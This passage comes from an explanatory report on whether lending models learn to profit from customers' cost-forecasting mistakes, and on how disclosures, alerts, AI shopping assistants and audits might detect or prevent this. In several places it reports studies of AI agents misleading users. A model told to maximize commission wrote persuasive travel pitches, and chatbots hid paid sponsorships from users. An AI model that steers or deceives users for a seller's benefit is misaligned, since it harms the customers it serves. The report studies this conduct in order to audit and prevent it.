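Other explanations are possible. Borrowers who ran short of money might have chosen to keep paying their banks and default on the online lender. Di Maggio and Yao found no support for this, and the online lenders' customers also fell behind more often on their other debts. The lenders might have been bad at judging risk, in which case the defaults were the lenders' mistake and probably cost them money. Or some people might have borrowed online because they knew their finances were about to get worse,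 which would be hard to see in credit records.

A 2015 court ruling cast doubt on whether online lenders could enforce high-interest loans in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Online credit to riskier borrowers there fell by about 17 percent, and banks did not replace the loans. Delinquencies also fell, which suggests that some people had been borrowing more than they could manage.

This doesn't show that a model picked those people out. Online lenders offer a quick application and often promise the money within 48 hours, which may attract impatient borrowers without any targeting. Defaults also usually lower the profit a model would predict from a customer. Credit records don't show whether these borrowers foresaw the trouble.

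### Why outsiders rarely see the objective

To prove that a model had learned to exploit customers, an investigator would need to know its objective, which customers received which offers, and what those customers expected to pay. Outsiders seldom get all of this from the same firm. The study of Didi's loan software disclosed a profit objective but not what customers expected to pay. Allcott and colleagues measured customers' expectations, but at a payday lender whose prices they treated as fixed.

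Firms often treat their pricing models as trade secrets. The Markup and Consumer Reports reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings and found detailed customer data only in Maryland's, because regulators there had asked for more information. Georgia rejected a similar plan, but an official said the law required him to keep the details confidential. Officials in New Mexico had approved a filing without reviewing it and did not know whether Allstate was using a retention model in their state. Louisiana's chief insurance actuary told The Markup that regulators "don't even know half the models' names."

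Outsiders have even less to examine in lending than in insurance. Insurers have to file their pricing plans, but US lenders generally don't have to submit their marketing or pricing models for approval.

The harm depends largely on what a firm predicts and how it uses the prediction, so a list of the data in its model would not settle the question either. A firm can use the same variables to predict how risky a customer is, how likely she is to leave or how much profit she will bring. Allstate nevertheless argued that regulators should approve its system because they had already approved each of the variables.

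Outsiders can sometimes work out what a system does without seeing the model. The Markup built a simple decision tree that used at most three yes-or-no questions to predict whether each Maryland policy would get a large increase, a small increase or no increase, and it was right 99.7 percent of the time. But the analysis required data on every customer, and it showed the pattern of price changes but not what Allstate had built the model to achieve.

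Enforcement cases rarely reveal a model's objective, because regulators can often prove deception without it. The FTC, for example, could compare Cleo's advertisements with the advances people received. Companies also often settle before a trial, and public documents may omit commercial details, such as the results of Credit Karma's test of the word "pre-approved."

When a model learns on its own to exploit customers' mistakes, the firm may also have no incriminating email like the one at FloatMe, because nobody there has noticed what the model is doing.

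## Do disclosures, alerts and AI shopping assistants protect customers?

By definition, a firm can't exploit a customer who forecasts correctly, whatever its model has learned. So better information could protect customers even from practices nobody at the firm has noticed, if it arrives in time and they can act on it.

### Payday loan costs on an envelope

*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse 2009; final version 2011) reports an experiment at 77 stores of a large US payday lending chain in the summer of 2008. The stores handed customers their loans in envelopes printed with different messages, and the researchers randomly chose the message for each store on each day. Some customers got the chain's usual envelope for comparison. About a fifth of the borrowers, 1,441 people, agreed to share their records, and the researchers tracked their borrowing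 from the chain for about four months.

| Message | What the envelope showed | Fall in average borrowing per pay period |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars | Borrowing $300 for three months costs $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card | $55 (23%) |
| Annual rate | A payday loan charges 443%, a car loan 18% and a credit card 16% | $38 (16%) |
| Typical repayment | How many times people usually renew before they repay | $28 (12%) |

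Only the dollar message clearly reduced how often people borrowed. People who saw it took a loan in about 48 percent of later pay periods, compared with 54 percent for people who got the usual envelope. A savings planner included with some envelopes made no difference.

Many borrowers don't seem to have added up the fees themselves. Bertrand and Morse later reached 185 of the borrowers by phone and asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months. About 40 percent said they didn't know, and most of the others gave the fee for a single pay period.

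Of the three messages, the one about typical repayment came closest to correcting borrowers' forecasts of how long their loans would last, but it seemed to reduce borrowing the least. Participants may have learned little from it, since they had taken an average of nine loans in the previous year and the experienced borrowers in Indiana already forecast well. The experiment was too small to rank the messages with confidence.

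The Credit Slips blog post *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) noted that the experiment had held the lender's behavior fixed, whereas under a permanent rule a lender might raise its fees or distract customers from the message. Such a rule took effect in Texas in January 2012, requiring payday lenders to give borrowers a notice that combined all three messages. *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2022) found that lending fell by 12 percent over the first six months. Wang and Burke's 2021 working paper found no sign that lenders had raised prices to compensate. The notice put some people off borrowing altogether, but it had little effect on how often the others renewed.

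Austin and Dallas went further by limiting payday loans to 20 percent of a borrower's gross monthly income and requiring borrowers to repay a quarter of the original sum with each renewal. Lending fell by 61 percent in Austin and 44 percent in Dallas, but only once the cities began enforcing the rules, months after they took effect. A larger fall in lending doesn't necessarily mean better protection, because a limit also stops loans that borrowers understood and wanted.

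### A text message before the fee

A bank often knows that a fee is coming before the customer does. In *Time to act*, Adams, Grubb and colleagues (2018) tested whether telling customers would help. From November 2017 to April 2018, two large UK banks enrolled randomly chosen customers in text alerts that the customers could turn off. More than a million customers took part, including the comparison groups, and each bank sent each kind of alert to roughly 34,000 to 38,000 of them.

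In the UK, an arranged overdraft is a credit line that the bank and customer agree in advance. A customer who exceeds its limit, or goes below zero without one, is using an unarranged overdraft. Unarranged overdrafts usually cost more at the time.

| What triggered the alert | Who received it | Effect on average monthly overdraft charges |
|---|---|---|
| An unarranged overdraft or a payment about to fail | Customers without an arranged overdraft | 46p lower (18%) |
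| An unarranged overdraft or a payment about to fail | Customers with an arranged overdraft | 39p lower (4%) |
| Use of an arranged overdraft | Customers with an arranged overdraft | 28p lower (3%) at one bank, 45p lower (7%) at the other |
| A balance below £100 | Customers with only an unarranged overdraft | 20p lower (5%) at one bank, no clear effect at the other |
| A balance below £100 | Customers with no overdraft | No clear effect |

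The averages are small partly because they include many customers who paid no charges in the first place.

The alerts in the first two rows gave customers a deadline for moving money into the account to avoid the charge. The low-balance alerts had no deadline, and most were probably false alarms. In earlier records from two banks, customers without an arranged overdraft who fell below £100 went on to overdraw only 12 to 14 percent of the time.

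The customers who paid the most in charges often benefited least. At one bank, the alert about using an arranged overdraft cut charges by 23 percent among customers who had paid none in the previous six months. It made no clear difference to the heaviest users, who kept paying an average of more than £27 a month.

Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Sending out an SMS*, based on these experiments, that just-in-time alerts would save UK customers £170 million to £240 million a year. That estimate reflects prices before the UK replaced fixed overdraft fees with interest in 2020. Customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using their savings or cheaper credit on a card, but the alerts helped them save less than half of what they could have saved this way.

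### Credit card warnings that didn't reduce debt

A UK cardholder who owes £1,000 and pays only the minimum each month typically takes about 18 and a half years to clear the debt. The minimum starts at about £25 and shrinks as the balance falls. If she kept paying £25, she would clear it in about five years and save more than £750 in interest.

*Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022) reports two trials of whether repayment information helps cardholders. In the first, a lender added a chart to the monthly statements of some of 29,683 cardholders. The chart showed how long repayment would take if they paid only the minimum, and how much they would need to pay to clear the debt in one, two or three years. In the second, three lenders sent similar charts by letter or email to some of 153,758 cardholders who had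 set up automatic minimum payments.

The charts did not reduce debt after six months in the first trial or nine months in the second, apart from one result at one lender that did not appear at the others. At most, one or two cardholders in a hundred changed their automatic payments. A 2009 US law put similar figures on every card statement, also with little or no effect on repayment overall. Some US cardholders cut their payments to the amount that would clear the debt in three years, perhaps because they took it as a recommendation.

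A survey after the second UK trial found that 96 percent of respondents who hadn't received a chart underestimated how long repayment would take if they paid only the minimum. The charts reduced this error, but most people who had received one still underestimated the time. Only 2.9 percent of those contacted answered the survey, so the exact figures may be off. Because so few estimates became accurate, the trial doesn't show what cardholders would do if they knew the true repayment time.

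Another trial, reported by Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, changed the choices offered to 40,708 people who had just opened a credit card. When the lender removed the button for automatic minimum payments from the sign-up page, the share choosing them fell from 36.9 to 9.6 percent. Six months later, customers' debt was no lower. Many had picked a fixed amount barely above the minimum. Others had set up no automatic payment and then missed some bills, or had cut back on extra manual payments.

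Lack of cash seems to be the main reason. Half of the cardholders whose bank records were available in the study had nearly emptied their accounts at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card. A correct forecast can't help someone pay if she doesn't have the money. Pushing her to pay may also lead to other fees. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite research by Medina (2021), who found that card payment reminders reduced late fees but led to more overdraft fees.

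### Telling customers about their own use

An APR helps a payday borrower compare loans of the same length, but it doesn't help her predict how long she will owe, which is what she gets wrong. The typical $350 loan has an APR of 391 percent whether she repays after two weeks and pays $52.50 in fees or keeps renewing for 16 weeks and pays $420.

Oren Bar-Gill and other legal scholars have proposed that firms also tell each customer how she has used the product and what that has cost her. The average borrower in the envelope experiment had taken nine loans of about $372 in a year. At $15 per $100, those loans cost her about $500 in fees, and the chain could have told her so. She might then have found it harder to believe that she would need only one more loan.

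UK banks have tried something similar by sending customers an annual summary of their overdraft charges. Hunt, Kelly and Garavito (2015), in *Message received?*, used data from two large banks, including 500,000 customers of one, and found that the summaries had no effect on charges. But the summaries arrived long after customers could have avoided the fees, unlike the alerts that worked, which arrived in time. A lender could show a borrower her own record just as she applies to renew, though the failure of the summaries is a good reason to test this before requiring it.

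A first-time borrower has no borrowing record to show, and the newcomers in Indiana misjudged most. Her lender may still be able to use similar customers' records to predict what she will pay. In the earlier example, she chooses between a flat loan that costs $150 and an introductory loan that costs $20, or $290 if she repays late. If the lender's model estimates a 60 percent chance that she will repay late, her expected cost on the introductory loan is $182, so the flat loan is the better choice.

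If the customer's chance of repaying late is above 48 percent, the introductory loan earns the lender more and costs her more. The lender already estimates that chance to decide which loan to offer her, and she needs the same estimate to choose the cheaper one. Telling her that an algorithm chose the offer, as some pricing laws now require, wouldn't give her that estimate.

A bank could do the same with overdrafts. The records it uses to set a customer's overdraft limit could also help it predict whether next week's rent will overdraw her account. Alerts based on that prediction might cause fewer false alarms than alerts sent to everybody whose balance falls below £100. Some would still be mistaken, but they would do less harm than Hello Digit's mistaken transfers.

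Few lenders would volunteer such forecasts, because of the curse of debiasing. If the law required them, lenders would have a reason to make them too optimistic, so someone would need to check them against actual outcomes. About 60 percent of the borrowers who were told they had a 60 percent chance of being late should turn out to be late.

### An AI that shops for the customer

An AI assistant that works for the customer could read the contract and add up the fees without the lender's help. Customers would gain less if sellers adapted their offers to the assistant.

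Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated a market with two sellers of a subscription that has setup charges, usage fees and conditional credits. Each seller chose one of three prices and one of three ways to describe the same fees, some harder to follow than others. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, bought one subscription or neither. In one version, the model wrote out the calculation for each contract, and ordinary software computed the totals and picked the better deal. In another, the model received the correct totals and made the choice itself.

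When Ning weighted every combination of prices and descriptions equally, the version with the calculator made the best choice 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version that received the totals. Mistakes by the version that received the totals also cost more on average.

Ning then let the sellers respond. Ning looked for stable patterns of prices and descriptions, in which neither seller could earn more by changing its own, and used the one that was worst for customers. The customer's gain, which is roughly the value of the service minus its price, was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the totals. Customers were therefore worse off with the calculator, even though the assistant was more accurate with it. The assistant's remaining errors may have been the kind that make high prices or confusing descriptions profitable, but Ning did not isolate the cause.

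| Version of the assistant | Best choice, all offers equally likely | Customer's gain in the worst lasting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 84% | 33 units |
| Correct totals | 69% | 53 units |

This reversal is uncertain. It held when Ning worked out the sellers' strategies from 32 of the 48 simulated situations and applied them to the other 16. But when Ning resampled the situations and worked out new strategies each time, the difference ranged from a 13-unit advantage for the calculator to a 34-unit advantage for the totals.

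The simulation also fixed how much of the service the customer would use, so the assistant didn't have to predict it. An assistant helping a borrower would have to predict when she will repay. If she says she will repay in two weeks but takes longer, the assistant's total will be wrong even if it adds up the fees correctly. An assistant with access to her bank records could question her plan, but it would lack the lender's records of how thousands of similar borrowers had repaid.

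Sellers can also write descriptions that appeal to the assistant. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications. They added a sentence to one product's description, then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The audit covered 113,472 choices by seven models. These are the price increases that four sentences could offset for headphones:

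| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product's description said that 1 in 10 buyers returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. People also respond to this kind of marketing, as the South African loan letters showed.

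The three models in the table almost never chose a product that cost 10 percent more than an identical one, so their results are fairly comparable. Amazon's Nova Micro was much less sensitive to price and kept choosing the headphones with the best-seller claim even when they cost more than twice as much as the others.

Following a best-seller claim isn't necessarily a mistake, since popularity can be a sign of quality. Being swayed by the sentence about buyers who keep the product is harder to defend, because both descriptions contain the same fact. A payday lender could do the same by saying that four in five borrowers eventually repay, rather than that one in five defaults. The audit didn't cover loans, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current assistants may respond differently.

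### Who would get the help?

Firms can respond to a disclosure by shifting to charges it doesn't cover. Texas payday lenders don't seem to have done this in the first six months, but a payday loan has few features to change. A card issuer could raise its interest rate when a warning reduces its income from late fees. A forecast of everything the customer will pay would be harder to get around than a warning about one fee, because it would include the higher interest.

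The customers who most need help may also be the least likely to look for it. Only 3 to 8 percent of UK bank customers had signed up for any alert by early 2015. When one bank emailed customers to suggest low-balance alerts, about 9 percent signed up, and charges didn't fall. Automatic enrollment largely solves the sign-up problem, since 90 to 99 percent of customers kept the setting they were given, but it doesn't help people who see the alert and have no money to move. The messages in the envelope experiment also had more effect on borrowers who said they had good self-control.

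For now, a customer usually has to choose an AI assistant herself and trust it with her bank records. If mostly people who already compare prices do this, the others will be no better protected. They could even end up worse off, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where joining bonuses shrink as fewer customers pay the hidden fees. Balzer and Young warn that weak protection can make people less careful. A customer who trusts her assistant may likewise stop checking the terms herself.

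## How could an auditor detect learned exploitation?

A customer sees only the offers she receives, so neither she nor her AI assistant can tell whether a lender treats other people differently. An auditor might be able to. The auditor could be a regulator's examiner, an outside firm or the lender's own compliance staff, and would need:

- the model's objective, including what the lender counts as profit and over how many months;
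- every offer that each customer could have received, and how likely the system was to choose each one;
- the revenue from each customer, split into interest, late fees, transfer fees and other charges;
- the records of A/B tests and other experiments;
- some measure of what customers expected to pay.

A lender should already have everything except the last item. It could collect that by surveying a sample of customers when they sign up, as researchers did with payday borrowers in Indiana.

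### Comparing profit at equal risk

If a lender sets each borrower's interest rate according to risk, it should earn roughly the same return on every group of borrowers. A higher return on one group suggests that the lender charges that group more than its risk justifies. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used this idea, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, to test a large US online lender for discrimination.

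The study covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. Software had made every approval and pricing decision. The lender shared its model's inputs, its target return for each loan and each borrower's monthly repayments. Lenders generally can't ask about race or gender, so this one had estimated them from borrowers' names and addresses.

Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate the lender really earned once defaults and early repayments are included:

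| Borrowers | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

On a $10,000 loan with no missed payments, the gap between women and men would come to about $130 over three years.

The likely cause was inaccurate risk predictions. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar model on the same information. Their model overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often Black borrowers would. The lender's model probably made the same errors, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

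Two other explanations for the lender's lower profits on men and Black borrowers didn't match the evidence. The lender aimed for a higher return on riskier loans, but these borrowers were riskier than average, so this should have made them more profitable. They might also have been better at turning down expensive offers. Coots and colleagues used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate the lender's profit if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained.

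The lender therefore seems to have charged women more than their risk justified, but this doesn't mean women misjudged what they would pay. The same comparison could detect a lender that charges naive customers more, but only if the auditor knows which customers are naive.

To identify naive borrowers, auditors need a trait that the lender recorded before the loan, such as the number of recent loans, and a survey showing that people with this trait underestimate their costs on average. If auditors instead sorted borrowers by how wrong their forecasts turned out to be, they would count people who were merely unlucky as naive.

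To find exploitation that depends on repeat borrowing, auditors would also have to compare dollars of profit per customer, including fees and repeat loans, rather than only rates of return. A payday lender that charges $65 every two weeks on a $375 loan earns about 17 percent per pay period, whether the borrower repays on the first due date or renews seven times. But the lender collects $65 in the first case and $520 in the second.

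The period over which outcomes are measured also matters. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2018) studied 45,687 first-time applications to a UK lender whose first loans averaged about £290, at an APR of 663 percent. After a month, borrowers in good standing could "top up" the loan to its original amount. Repayment of the original loan explained only about 25 percent of the variation in the lender's long-run profit, while the number of loans a borrower took explained 41 percent.

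Dobbie and colleagues measured a lender's profit on borderline applicants by comparing its loan examiners, who were assigned applicants in rotation and varied in how lenient they were. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 70 of every 100 applicants and earns the company £18,000, while a strict one lends to 60 and earns it £15,000. Since their applicants are alike on average, the ten extra loans must have earned about £300 each. In the study, borderline applicants who were immigrants earned the lender about £760 each in the long run, compared with £195 for those born in the UK. But the two groups defaulted on their first loans about equally often, so an auditor who looked only at those defaults would have found no difference.

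Dobbie and colleagues interpret the gap as bias against immigrants, because the examiners were turning away profitable customers. They calculate that a machine-learning model trained on long-run profit would have removed this bias and earned 58 percent more on borderline applicants. That would benefit immigrants who wanted a loan and understood it. But at this lender, a model that maximizes long-run profit will tend to favor people who keep topping up their loans, and the study has no data on how often applicants expected to do that. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of such expensive credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown.

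Equal profits don't rule out exploitation either. Suppose newcomers and experienced borrowers each pay $300 on average, but newcomers expected to pay $120 and experienced borrowers $290. The lender earns the same from both groups, even though newcomers underestimated what they would pay by $180. Competition can also hide exploitation if it leads lenders to return the extra revenue to naive customers as a joining bonus. Where there is a profit gap, it may understate the harm, because an unsuitable deal can cost a customer more than it earns the firm, as in Balzer and Young's model.

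### Retraining the model without the unexpected revenue

A more direct approach would be to remove the model's reward for customers' mistakes and see whose offers change. This is a proposal, not an established audit method. The auditor would:

1. Ask a random sample of new customers how much they expect to pay in total, and use the answers to estimate what similar customers would expect to pay under each offer.
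2. Replace the revenue in the model's training records with these expected amounts, leaving the lender's costs and losses as they are.
3. Retrain the model by the same method and let the old and new versions choose offers for the same customers.
4. Check whether the customers whose offers change are the ones who tend to underestimate their costs.

In the earlier example of two borrowers with the same risk, the second borrower expected to pay $20 on the introductory loan. After subtracting $50 for expected losses, the new model would value that loan at −$30 instead of $240. The lender would then offer her the flat loan, which is still worth $100, and lose the $140 it had been making from her mistake. The first borrower's offer would stay the same.

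This test changes only the model's objective. If the offers change too, the model was choosing the original ones because of the unexpected revenue, whether or not anyone at the lender intended this. Retraining can also change some offers by chance, so the auditor should first retrain the original model several times to see how much its offers vary.

The result would be less clear if the model couldn't distinguish naive customers from others. For example, a group of slow repayers with similar records might all be going to pay $290 on the introductory loan, with some expecting this and the rest expecting to pay $20. The retrained model has to treat them alike, and it switches them to the flat loan only if more than about 52 percent expected to pay $20. If 45 percent did, the auditor would see no change, even though almost half the group had underestimated what they would pay.

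The auditor should use customers' forecasts of what they will pay, including those that turn out too high. Using the smaller of each customer's forecast and actual payment would make accurate forecasts look like mistakes. Suppose borrowers know that they have an even chance of paying $20 or $290, so they correctly expect to pay $155 on average. The smaller figure would be $20 in the first case and $155 in the second, which averages $87.50, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the other $67.50 to errors.

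US lenders already retrain models to reduce discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on this, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. When a model produces unequal results, most lenders in the study remove one input at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of versions and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Retraining is therefore practical, but a lender that depends heavily on customers' mistakes would lose far more than 2 percent of its profit by adopting the new model. Some modelers in the study resisted giving up any accuracy, and executives could overrule the fair-lending team.

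### Sending matched customers through the system

An auditor can also invent two customers who differ in only one respect and compare the offers they get. For example, both might have the same income, credit history and loan request, but only one has bank records in which spending jumps after payday. If the lender offers that customer the introductory loan more often, it should have to explain why. The auditor doesn't need to understand the model to run this test.

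*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) introduces a related test for AI travel agents that earn commission. Liu told one language model to maximize commission and had it write messages recommending travel packages. Each message was compared with a plain statement of the package's price, commission rate and extras. A second model played the traveler and rated both versions for things like trust and how well the package suited them. A fixed formula combined the ratings with the package's price and value to decide whether the traveler would accept. The traveler and the package stayed the same, so only the message could change the decision.

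Across 143 pairs, the simulated travelers accepted 56.6 percent of packages after the sales message and 49.0 percent after the plain statement, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. With another model as the traveler, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance. In a larger set of 270 pairs, this difference was about 3 points and was unlikely to be due to chance.

These numbers don't show how often real travelers would be misled. No people took part, and Liu chose cases where the traveler was close to undecided, so the messages had more influence than they would on most customers. The plain statement contained no sales language, so an enthusiastic message written in the traveler's interest might have had a similar effect. A fairer comparison would use a message the same model wrote when told to serve the traveler. Because both messages recommended the same package,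 the test would also miss an agent that steers customers by recommending a worse one.

An auditor could use the same paired design for a chatbot that recommends loans, but Liu's formula would need a major change because it uses a fixed price for each package, and the cost of a loan depends on how long the borrower takes to repay. The auditor could give each invented borrower a repayment pattern taken from real customers, then check whether the sales message makes slow repayers more likely to accept loans that are expensive for them. The auditor should also compare which loans the chatbot recommends, since the choice of loan may affect what a borrower pays more than the wording does.

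An auditor can test a public website or chatbot by posing as a customer. The FTC's 2023 order against Credit Karma, for example, lets FTC staff pose as consumers without telling the company. A lender's own system is harder to test, because an invented person has no credit file and can't easily apply for a real loan. The auditor would need a test copy of the system that accepts made-up records.

An auditor can't conclude much from comparing one pair of invented customers once, because AI systems often answer the same question differently each time. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. If an auditor runs each of two invented customers through a system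 100 times, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points in how often they get a given offer. Wu and colleagues ran their flight experiments 100 times for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. They also reworded the sponsorship instructions in two ways and found no significant change in recommendations, which makes it less likely that their results depended on particular wording.

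Scoring errors can also mislead an auditor. When Maier and colleagues first repeated those experiments, their results showed chatbots hiding the sponsorship in only 3 percent of cases, instead of the roughly 96 percent they expected. The model scoring the answers had also read the chatbots' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the user. Auditors should therefore publish their scoring code as well as a description of the test.

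Which invented customers the auditor uses may matter most, because a chatbot can behave well with typical users and mislead only the susceptible ones. At least some of the invented customers should resemble real customers who have misjudged their costs.

### Reading the experiment records

An auditor can learn from a firm's own experiments which designs earned more money and why the firm kept them. The Credit Karma order requires the company to keep records of A/B tests, surveys, interviews and eye-tracking studies, along with its revenue accounts and customers' complaints. The company must create these records for five years and keep each one for five years. But the duty to keep test records covers only research related to the order, which concerns claims about approval for loans and cards, so it probably wouldn't cover an experiment on how to display a late fee.

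An auditor would start by listing the firm's experiments on prices, fees, default settings and wording, and noting which metric decided each winner. The auditor would then find out what the customers who saw each version later paid. Since the firm showed the versions at random, the design probably caused any clear difference in later fees. A version that won on clicks or first-month revenue might have led to more late fees a year later.

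Higher fees alone don't prove that customers made a mistake, but firms could add a question to the experiment. Suppose a cash-advance app tests two sign-up screens and asks a random sample of users what they expect to pay over the next three months:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount users expect to pay | $40 | $35 |
| Average amount they pay | $45 | $70 |
| Average underestimate | $5 | $35 |

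Screen B earns the app $25 more per user, so it would win a test scored on revenue. But its users expect to pay less than those who saw screen A, which suggests that the extra revenue comes from a bigger mistake. If screen B's users had expected to pay $65, the auditor would have much less reason to worry.

Pricing software that adjusts its offers continually may never run a separate A/B test. An auditor can still use its records if it logs how likely it was to make each offer. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance of giving a certain kind of customer the flat loan. The auditor can then count each such customer who got the flat loan as ten, and so estimate what the whole group would have paid on it. The auditor can't do this if the software never gives those customers the flat loan.

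Test records can also be the best evidence of intent. An auditor might find that the firm tried a clearer screen, saw fee income fall and went back to the old one. If software chose between the screens automatically, the records may instead show that nobody looked at anything except revenue.

### How the results can mislead

All four tests are more convincing with good data on what customers expected, but surveys measure expectations imperfectly. As in Indiana, most borrowers may not answer, and those who do may not be typical. Being asked might also prompt customers to think about costs and act differently. Auditors can check for this by comparing the later payments of customers they surveyed with those of customers they randomly left out.

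Naivety and risk are also hard to separate. People who misjudge how long they will owe may default more often, which gives the lender a legitimate reason to charge them more. If the auditor ignores risk, ordinary risk pricing can look like exploitation. But comparing only people with the same risk score may hide some of the exploitation, because the score partly reflects late payments caused by earlier mistakes. Reporting both comparisons would be sensible.

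A profit gap can also come from the lender's own mistake, as it probably did for women in the online-lender audit. Suppose a lender expects to lose 10 percent of what it lends to naive customers and charges them accordingly, but loses only 6 percent. It earns an extra 4 percent of the amount lent even if those customers foresaw every charge. Auditors should compare the lender's predicted defaults with actual ones before attributing the gap to customers' forecasting errors.

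A lender might offer to explain its model instead of giving the auditor access to it. Common explanation tools list the few inputs that most affect a complex model's decisions on average, so they can leave out the behavior an auditor is looking for. For example, the list might accurately include income and past repayments but omit spending after payday, because it affects only the few customers who receive the introductory loan.

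Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, show that the choice of summary matters. They used credit records to simulate a lender with a complex risk model and a regulator who wants similar approval rates for minority and other applicants, but sees only a simple description of the model:

| What the regulator does | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 points |
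| Requires a very simple model | About 3.5 points |
| Sets limits using a general summary of a complex model | 0.9 points |
| Sets limits using a summary focused on differences between the groups | Close to zero |

The very simple model also predicted risk considerably worse than the complex ones. A similar focused summary for exploitation would describe how the model uses the inputs that best predict customers' forecasting errors. The auditor would need survey data to identify those inputs.

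Firms can also learn to pass a test without treating customers better. A lender could coach new customers to give higher forecasts in the survey, move its income from late fees to a charge that the auditor doesn't count, or make good offers to accounts that look like test accounts. Auditors can make this harder by changing the test accounts and keeping some of the survey data secret.

Lenders have dealt with a similar problem in testing for discrimination. Many lenders in the study by Black and colleagues don't let the people who build models see borrowers' estimated race. One gives its modelers a tool that checks for bias but limits how often they can use it, because running it 150 times could indirectly reveal that information. Customers' forecasts would need the same protection, with the added reason that a list of people who underestimate their costs could help a profit model find more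 of them.

### What lenders would have to report

An auditor who arrives after a complaint may find that the lender has replaced the model and deleted the old offers. Routine reporting would avoid this. Each test requires different records:

| Test | What the lender would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Profit comparison | Each customer's loans and payments over at least two years, predicted and actual defaults, and forecasts from a random sample of customers |
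| Retraining | The objective, the training records, the offers available to each customer and the revenue from each type of charge |
| Matched customers | A working test copy of the current system and a log of changes to it |
| Experiment records | Every version tried, the odds of showing each one, the score that decided the winner, and later fees and complaints |

Customers' forecasts are the main data that lenders would have to start collecting. It might be enough to ask customers how much they expect to pay in total and when they expect to be out of debt. If customers' errors typically differ from the average by about $400, 1,000 answers from a random sample would measure the average error to within about $25. A lender could publish the average expected and actual cost of each product without revealing how its model works, and give the detailed records only to examiners.

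Few lenders are likely to audit their forecasts voluntarily. People who work in fair lending told Black and colleagues that regular examinations by regulators motivated them more than the risk of lawsuits. One lawyer said that testing without a legal requirement could increase a firm's legal risk. Several interviewees also wanted regulators to say how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity, since firms were setting their own limits. Forecast audits would need a similar decision about how large an average error is acceptable. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) begins some of this work by turning the legal definition of an unfair practice into measurable criteria for a simulated lender, although it applies them to discrimination.

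## Which laws would catch it, and who enforces them?

An auditor who finds that a lender's model profits from customers' forecasting errors still has to show that the lender broke a law, and no US statute names this practice. The closest is the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP) in consumer finance, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices* (2024), the CFPB can also act against firms that provide services to lenders, so the ban could apply to a company that builds or runs the model.

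Suppose a lender offers the two $1,000 loans described earlier. The flat loan costs $150, and the introductory loan costs $20, or $290 if the borrower repays late. The lender states every charge correctly, but its model steers one borrower to the introductory loan when she wrongly expects to repay on time. She repays late and pays $140 more than the flat loan would have cost.

### Is it deceptive or unfair?

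A practice is deceptive if it misleads a customer or is likely to, her interpretation is reasonable, and the misleading point matters to her decision. This lender would probably pass that test, because everything it told her was true. It would be more likely to fail if the screen had called the introductory loan "the best choice for you", and a disclaimer in small print might not help. Gillis and colleagues cite a case against FleetCor, a fuel-card company, in which a federal court held that tiny disclaimers did not correct the overall impression its advertisements gave.

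Unfairness has three elements, and the first is substantial injury. Losing money usually counts unless the sum is trivial. A loss of $140 on a $1,000 loan seems large enough, especially if thousands of borrowers suffer it.

The second element is that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury. The lender's best defense is that the customer could have taken the flat loan or repaid on time. A regulator might reply that nobody avoids a cost she doesn't expect. But when the CFPB revoked its payday rule in 2020, it took the view that a borrower who knows the general risk can protect herself. Under that view, a sentence on the offer saying that most customers repay late might defeat the case, even if the borrower assumed she would be an exception.

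The third element is that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Suppose the lender invites 100 people to take the introductory loan and 60 repay late. Those 60 lose $140 each, or $8,400 in total, while the other 40 save $130 each, or $5,200. Borrowers as a group lose $3,200, which the lender gains. Because the lender expects the same losses on both loans, any profit it gains from the invitations is an equal loss to borrowers as a group.

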